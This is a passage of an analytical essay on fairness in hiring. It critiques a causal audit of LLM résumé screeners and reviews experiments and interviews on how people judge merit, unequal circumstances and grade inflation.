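The choice is questionable even as a reading of the law. Suppose Duke Power had used a screener that gave 30 points for a high school diploma and none for anything else. With the schooling figures from *Griggs*, white men would have averaged 10.2 points and Black men 3.6. The method would assign the whole 6.6-point gap to the qualification path, although the Court struck down this kind of requirement. Yu and colleagues say the employer would still have to demonstrate business necessity, but the audit can't help with that because it has no data on job performance.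 Such evidence is especially needed for years of experience, which barely predict performance in the studies that Sackett and colleagues reviewed.

Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, discusses a similar model for test questions. It permits group membership to affect answers through ability and treats only the remaining influence as unfair. Suk adds that permitting a path requires a justification that fits the purpose of the test. Yu and colleagues instead permit the path through a recorded degree, which may reflect ability but also reflects who could afford college.

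The audit has no variable for family background or school quality, so it cannot detect unequal access within the qualification path. It also cannot detect a preference for prestigious colleges, because the schools are invented and their names depend only on the level of the degree. The profiles come from people who already had jobs in each occupation, so the data omit anyone whom employers had kept out of it. If employers demanded more of women, the women in the data would be better qualified than the women who had applied, and the qualification effect would understate men's advantage among applicants.

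### Splitting education into skill and access

Which group a screener seems to favor can depend on whether the permitted path includes education. When Llama 3.1 scored accountants, white applicants had a total advantage of 0.66 points over everyone else. They gained 2.42 points through qualifications but lost 1.35 through proxies and 0.42 through the estimated direct effect.

Suppose that half of the qualification effect in this result is a measurement difference, 30 percent is a skill difference, and the remaining 20 percent has nothing to do with access. These shares are invented. The table adds up everything an auditor considers unfair, and a positive number means the screener unfairly favors white applicants.

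| What the auditor considers unfair | Unfair effect |
|---|---|
| Direct and proxy effects only, as in PopResume | −1.77 |
| Also the measurement difference | −0.55 |
| Also the skill that unequal access built | +0.17 |
| The whole qualification effect | +0.66 |

A defender of formal equality of opportunity would use the second row and conclude that the screener is unfair to white applicants. Someone who thinks nobody should gain from better access to resources would use the third row and conclude the opposite. With these estimates, the sum of the effects changes sign once the auditor attributes more than about 73 percent of the qualification effect to unfair causes. Adding the effects also assumes that a point gained through schooling cancels a point lost through a name. An auditor who doubts this should report the effects separately.

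PopResume lacks the data needed to calculate the real shares. To find the measurement difference, auditors would need to know how well people with the same degree perform at work. To find the part due to access, they would need information about families and schools. Parents' income might help explain gaps between races, but it would explain much less of a gap between men and women, since brothers and sisters grow up in the same households. Auditors studying that gap would have to look at influences such as who was encouraged to study computing or who left work to care for children.

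Comparing white applicants with everyone else puts Black and Asian applicants in one group, although their access to education may differ a great deal. Among software developers, Llama 3.1's qualification effect favored non-white applicants by 0.70 points, perhaps because many Asian developers have advanced degrees. Attributing a single share of the effect to unequal access would make little sense for such a mixed group.

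### The age of the models

Mistral 7B came out in 2023, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and InternVL2 in 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025. All except GPT-4o were small or inexpensive models even when they were new. Employers may still use such models to screen large numbers of résumés cheaply, but the counts are weak evidence of how current models would score the same applicants. Among accountants, Mistral 7B scored white applicants 4.27 points lower than everyone else on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored them 1.17 points higher on the same text résumés. Because results differ between models, an employer would need an audit of the particular model it uses. Yu and colleagues have published their code and dataset, so auditors can apply the method to newer models.

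## Experiments on how people judge merit

An auditor who uses PopResume has to decide which effects are unfair, and could do so by asking people what they consider fair. Economists and psychologists have studied how people make such judgments, usually by showing them workers or applicants who performed under unequal circumstances.

### Two workers with different piece rates

In experiments with about 9,000 participants, *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2025) tested whether Americans hold people responsible for choices influenced by unequal circumstances. In the main experiment, which Andre's 2023 working paper describes in detail, online workers could do as many email-lookup tasks as they liked, and a lottery set each worker's pay at $0.50 or $0.10 per task. Then 653 people from the general population each divided the combined earnings of two workers, one paid at each rate, according to what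 they thought each worker deserved.

Each participant did this for seven invented scenarios and one real one, without knowing which was real. Andre carried out 100 participants' decisions about the real scenario, so their choices could affect what workers earned.

The two versions of the experiment differed in when the workers learned their rate. In the control version they learned it only after finishing, so both faced the same prospects while working. In the treatment version they knew it from the start, and the low rate discouraged them from working. They averaged 16.8 tasks at the high rate and 5.0 at the low rate. Someone who wanted to allow for this discouragement would give the low-rate worker more in the treatment version than in the control version, even if the number of tasks was the same.

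| | Low-rate worker's average share of the money |
|---|---|
| Before participants divided it | 31.9% |
| Workers learned their rate afterward | 44.1% |
| Workers knew their rate from the start | 43.6% |

The participants made no such allowance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to 0.8 percentage points, so any extra compensation was tiny. When Andre pooled this experiment with two variations, for a total of 2,409 participants, the estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.7.

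Participants corrected for part of the lottery's effect. They moved money to the low-rate worker to make up for the lower pay per task, but not to make up for the fewer tasks that worker did because of the low rate.

### A moral view or missing information

The participants knew that pay affects effort. They guessed that workers did 3.46 times as many tasks at the high rate as at the low rate, close to the true figure of 3.33. Andre also had 274 other people read about this effect, with comments from workers, just before they divided the money. This group gave the low-rate worker 43.5 percent of the money, about the same as the other participants did.

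The participants didn't know how the particular worker they were judging would have behaved at the higher rate. In a further experiment with 945 participants, new workers committed in advance to a number of tasks at each rate, and the lottery then decided which commitment they had to keep. Some participants learned that the low-rate worker would have done no more at the high rate, and they paid that worker about as much as participants who had no such information did. Others learned that the low-rate worker would have matched the high-rate worker, and they gave the low-rate worker 9.7 percentage points more than the first group did, which almost doubled the worker's share.

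Participants disagreed with one another, which that average does not show. Andre used a range of scenarios to estimate how common four views are. The last column shows what each view implies in one scenario, where the high-rate worker did 35 tasks and the low-rate worker did 15 but would have done 35 at the high rate.

| View | Share of participants | Low-rate worker's share of the money |
|---|---|---|
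| Reward what people actually chose to do | 40% | 30% |
| Reward what they would have done in equal circumstances | 28% | 50% |
| Leave the original pay alone | 16% | 8% |
| Always pay equally | 15% | 50% |

Many people in the first group understood what the worker would have done and still thought it irrelevant. One wrote, "I went with what was. Not what could've been." Andre gives arguments for both of the first two views. For the first, a worker who did little avoided the trouble of working, so it seems odd to pay for work that nobody did. For the second, it seems inconsistent to say that circumstances shouldn't affect what people deserve and then let circumstances affect it through people's choices.

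The second group is more puzzling, because these participants could have used the average worker's response to pay as a guess. If the low-rate worker responded as the average worker does, 15 tasks at the low rate would become about 50 at the high rate, or 59 percent of the pair's total. If all of the 28 percent had acted on that guess in the main experiment, the average share in this scenario would have risen by about 8 points. Andre found no significant rise in any scenario. These participants seem to want evidence about the individual worker, and without it they judge by what that worker did.

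### Ana and Ben under each view

The email task required effort but no special skill, so these results apply only to the part of T that comes from practice. When Ana practiced for 1 unit and Ben for 2, someone who rewards actual effort would say that Ben deserves more. Someone who rewards effort in equal circumstances would ask how much Ana would have practiced with Ben's access, and would say that she deserves more if the answer is 3 units and that Ben does if it is still 1. Employers almost never know the answer, and Andre's results suggest that many people who don't know it would favor Ben whichever view they hold.

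The causal model of Ana's score doesn't provide the answer either, because it has no arrow from access to practice. Changing her access therefore leaves her T at 5. An analyst could add the arrow and assume that good access gives everyone two more units of practice, which would put Ana at 3 without it. But that figure would rest on a guess about people in general, whereas Andre's participants responded to a commitment made by the worker they were judging. People who won't act on an average might still accept the model's figure for Ana because it looks like a fact about her.

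In another of Andre's experiments, when the inequality had arisen unfairly, for instance because one worker had selfishly taken the high pay rate, more people rewarded workers for the effort they would have made in equal circumstances.

People often did not compensate a worker for discrimination they knew about. In one of several stories that Andre gave to 1,222 people, a racist boss has never promoted an employee of color. A white employee works hard and gets a promotion and a $10,000 bonus, while a Black employee doesn't try. 42 percent of participants gave the Black employee any of the bonus, and his average share was 14 percent. When participants learned that he would have worked equally hard under a fair boss, these figures rose by 23 and 14 percentage points. In a separate survey, 81 percent called the circumstances in this story unfair, but 96 percent said it was fair that the employees'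 different choices led to unequal outcomes.

Other research finds that people are more sensitive to applicants' circumstances. *Can selecting the most qualified candidate be unfair?* (Goya-Tocchetto, Kay and Payne, 2024) reports five studies with 3,318 people. Learning about applicants' socioeconomic advantages and disadvantages made participants less likely to consider it fair to choose the most qualified applicant, and more supportive of programs to promote socioeconomic diversity. *Equity in employment* (Richter, 2024) reports that this was true of both liberals and conservatives.

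Munguia Gomez (2023), in *Fairness and Merit in the Selection of Advantaged and Disadvantaged Applicants*, also found that people became more willing to admit college applicants after learning of their disadvantages, apparently because they inferred that these applicants had worked harder. Andre's participants didn't need to infer effort because they saw the exact number of tasks. This may explain part of the difference, and it suggests that knowing about Ana's poor schooling would help her most with an employer who can't see how much she practiced.

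### High marks from lenient graders

In Andre's experiments, people who ignored circumstances hadn't necessarily made a mistake. *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) examines whether evaluators allow for how easy it was to get a high mark, a question that more plausibly has a right answer.

In one experiment, 23 admissions officers at a selective American university chose which four of nine fictitious business school applicants to admit. The officers saw each applicant's grade average and the average at the applicant's college, and the instructions described the colleges as similar in quality and selectivity. The table shows how often the officers admitted each applicant.

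| College's average grade | Applicant 0.3 below it | Applicant at the average | Applicant 0.3 above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0% | 9% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 4% | 57% | 87% |
| 3.6 | 30% | 91% | 96% |

A below-average student from the most lenient college had a slightly better chance than an above-average student from the strictest one. In a similar exercise, 129 executives rated airport managers for promotion. On a seven-point scale, they scored managers at airports that had always been punctual about half a point higher than managers elsewhere who had done equally well relative to their airport's history.

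The admissions officers may have doubted that the colleges were equally good. A third experiment mostly avoids this problem. Contestants guessed people's weights from photographs, and the researchers randomly assigned half of the contestants to lenient marking, which accepted any guess within 30 pounds, and the other half to strict marking, which accepted only guesses within 4 pounds. The 156 participants in the analysis knew this, could see every guess, and could win money by picking the three contestants who would do best in the next round. Even so, 81 percent of their picks were leniently marked contestants. The mistake made little difference, since their picks got 3.56 out of 10 answers right in the next round, compared with 3.67 for the contestants whose earlier guesses had been most accurate.

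Swift and colleagues also examined real applications to four American business schools. Among otherwise similar applicants with the same grades, those from colleges that graded generously were almost as likely to be admitted as those from stricter colleges. This fits the experiments, but admissions offices may not have known each college's average grade, and the more generous colleges may have had strengths the data didn't record.

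Francesca Gino was one of the paper's four authors, and questions later arose about data in some of her other work. Co-author Don Moore reports that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of these four studies. His report appears on Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for papers Gino co-authored.

A newer experiment found a similar error among people with a financial reason to be accurate. In *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) recruited 926 Americans, about half of whom had taken part in real hiring, to act as hiring managers and estimate candidates' math test scores from letter grades. Some managers saw grades from B− to B+ and others saw grades from A− to A+, but the researchers had told everyone that both scales applied to the same candidates, with about equal numbers at each grade.

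The two groups of managers put the cutoffs between grades in nearly the same places, so they seem to have understood that the scales were equivalent. Yet they estimated scores 4.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher for the A grades than for the corresponding B grades, and offered higher wages. Pu and colleagues also cite studies of real labor markets where inflated grades raised earnings at first but the advantage faded as employers learned how able the workers were.

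If access improved Ben's score but not his ability to do the job, his two extra points are like lenient marking, and an employer who wants the best performer should ignore them. These experiments suggest that many evaluators wouldn't, even if told exactly how much access adds. Training that only makes evaluators aware of unequal access may therefore do less than correcting the scores before evaluators see them.

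### What recruiters and job seekers call fair

Interviews let people raise their own concerns instead of choosing among an experiment's few fixed options. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people about software that suggests candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. They interviewed 10 recruiters, 16 other employees of the agency, nine job seekers and five company representatives for 30 to 45 minutes each. They first asked people what fairness in hiring meant to them. Later they asked about hypothetical cases, such as a list with only men at the top, and how to check whether a list of 20 candidates was fair. They then grouped the answers by theme.

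Almost all participants stressed qualifications. A few thought nothing else mattered, but most thought candidates had to be qualified before other considerations applied. Several said a list should reflect the pool of qualified people, so if 5 of 25 qualified candidates are women, about one in five people on the list should be women. Only one participant fully supported equal quotas.

Kaya and Bogers combined these views into a definition under which all qualified candidates for a job should have the same chance of coming to a recruiter's attention, being contacted or applying, regardless of characteristics such as age or sex. This is closer to Carey's lottery than to ranking candidates from best to worst. But the definition leaves open what makes someone qualified, and the interviewees disagreed about that. One sales manager counted personality as a qualification, and another counted fitting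 in with a company's culture. The definition also covers only people who are already qualified, so a list could satisfy it even if poor schooling had kept many people from qualifying.

The interviews show which concerns came up, but not how common they are. Managers at the agency suggested most of the employees to interview, and the job seekers came from the agency's panel.

### Whether popular judgment should choose the measure

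Public judgments of merit matter because it isn't obvious that programmers alone should make the moral choices behind a fairness measure. People who use or depend on a hiring system also notice things that a programmer might miss. One agency employee pointed out that equally qualified candidates on the second page of results never hear about the job. Public views also affect which policies can last. Andre expects people who reward actual choices to support equalizing circumstances in advance but to resist compensating for unequal circumstances afterward.

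However, the answer can depend on how the question is asked. Munguia Gomez had people choose either between two applicants or between two policies that would favor the same kinds of applicants. In two of the studies, one applicant had a higher test score and a richer family. In the study of technology workers, one applicant was a man who scored 8.1 on a coding assignment and the other was a woman who scored 8.0. The table shows how many people favored the higher scorer.

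| Participants | Choosing an applicant | Choosing a policy |
|---|---|---|
| 190 admissions officers and counselors | 70% | 37% |
| 360 people, mostly in technology jobs | 64% | 53% |
| 802 members of the public | 57% | 46% |

The first row uses only each person's first decision. When the officers then made the other kind of decision, about 40 percent reversed their preference within minutes. In the last study, the policy would apply to only two applicants, so choosing a policy had the same consequences as choosing a person. Munguia Gomez proposes that people think more about what each applicant has earned when they choose a person, and relatively more about the overall balance between groups when they choose a policy. An employer who surveyed its staff could therefore get support for either kind of measure by how it worded the question.

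Even a stable and popular judgment could be wrong. Carey argues that most people are mistaken in thinking that justice requires hiring the most qualified applicant. A measure based on public opinion would also include any common prejudice. Andre studied choices rather than abilities, so the surveys do not test Mulligan's claim that people are happy to let inherited talent count.

If people treat lenient marks as proof of ability, they have misread the evidence, and a fairness measure shouldn't repeat their mistake. But if they know what a worker would have done and still reward only what the worker did, they are taking a moral position that more data won't refute. A useful survey would therefore explain what a score measures before asking what should count, and would ask about both policies and people. The results might still not settle which view to adopt. The most common view in Andre's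 estimates had the support of 40 percent of participants, so an employer who adopted it would go against the other 60 percent.
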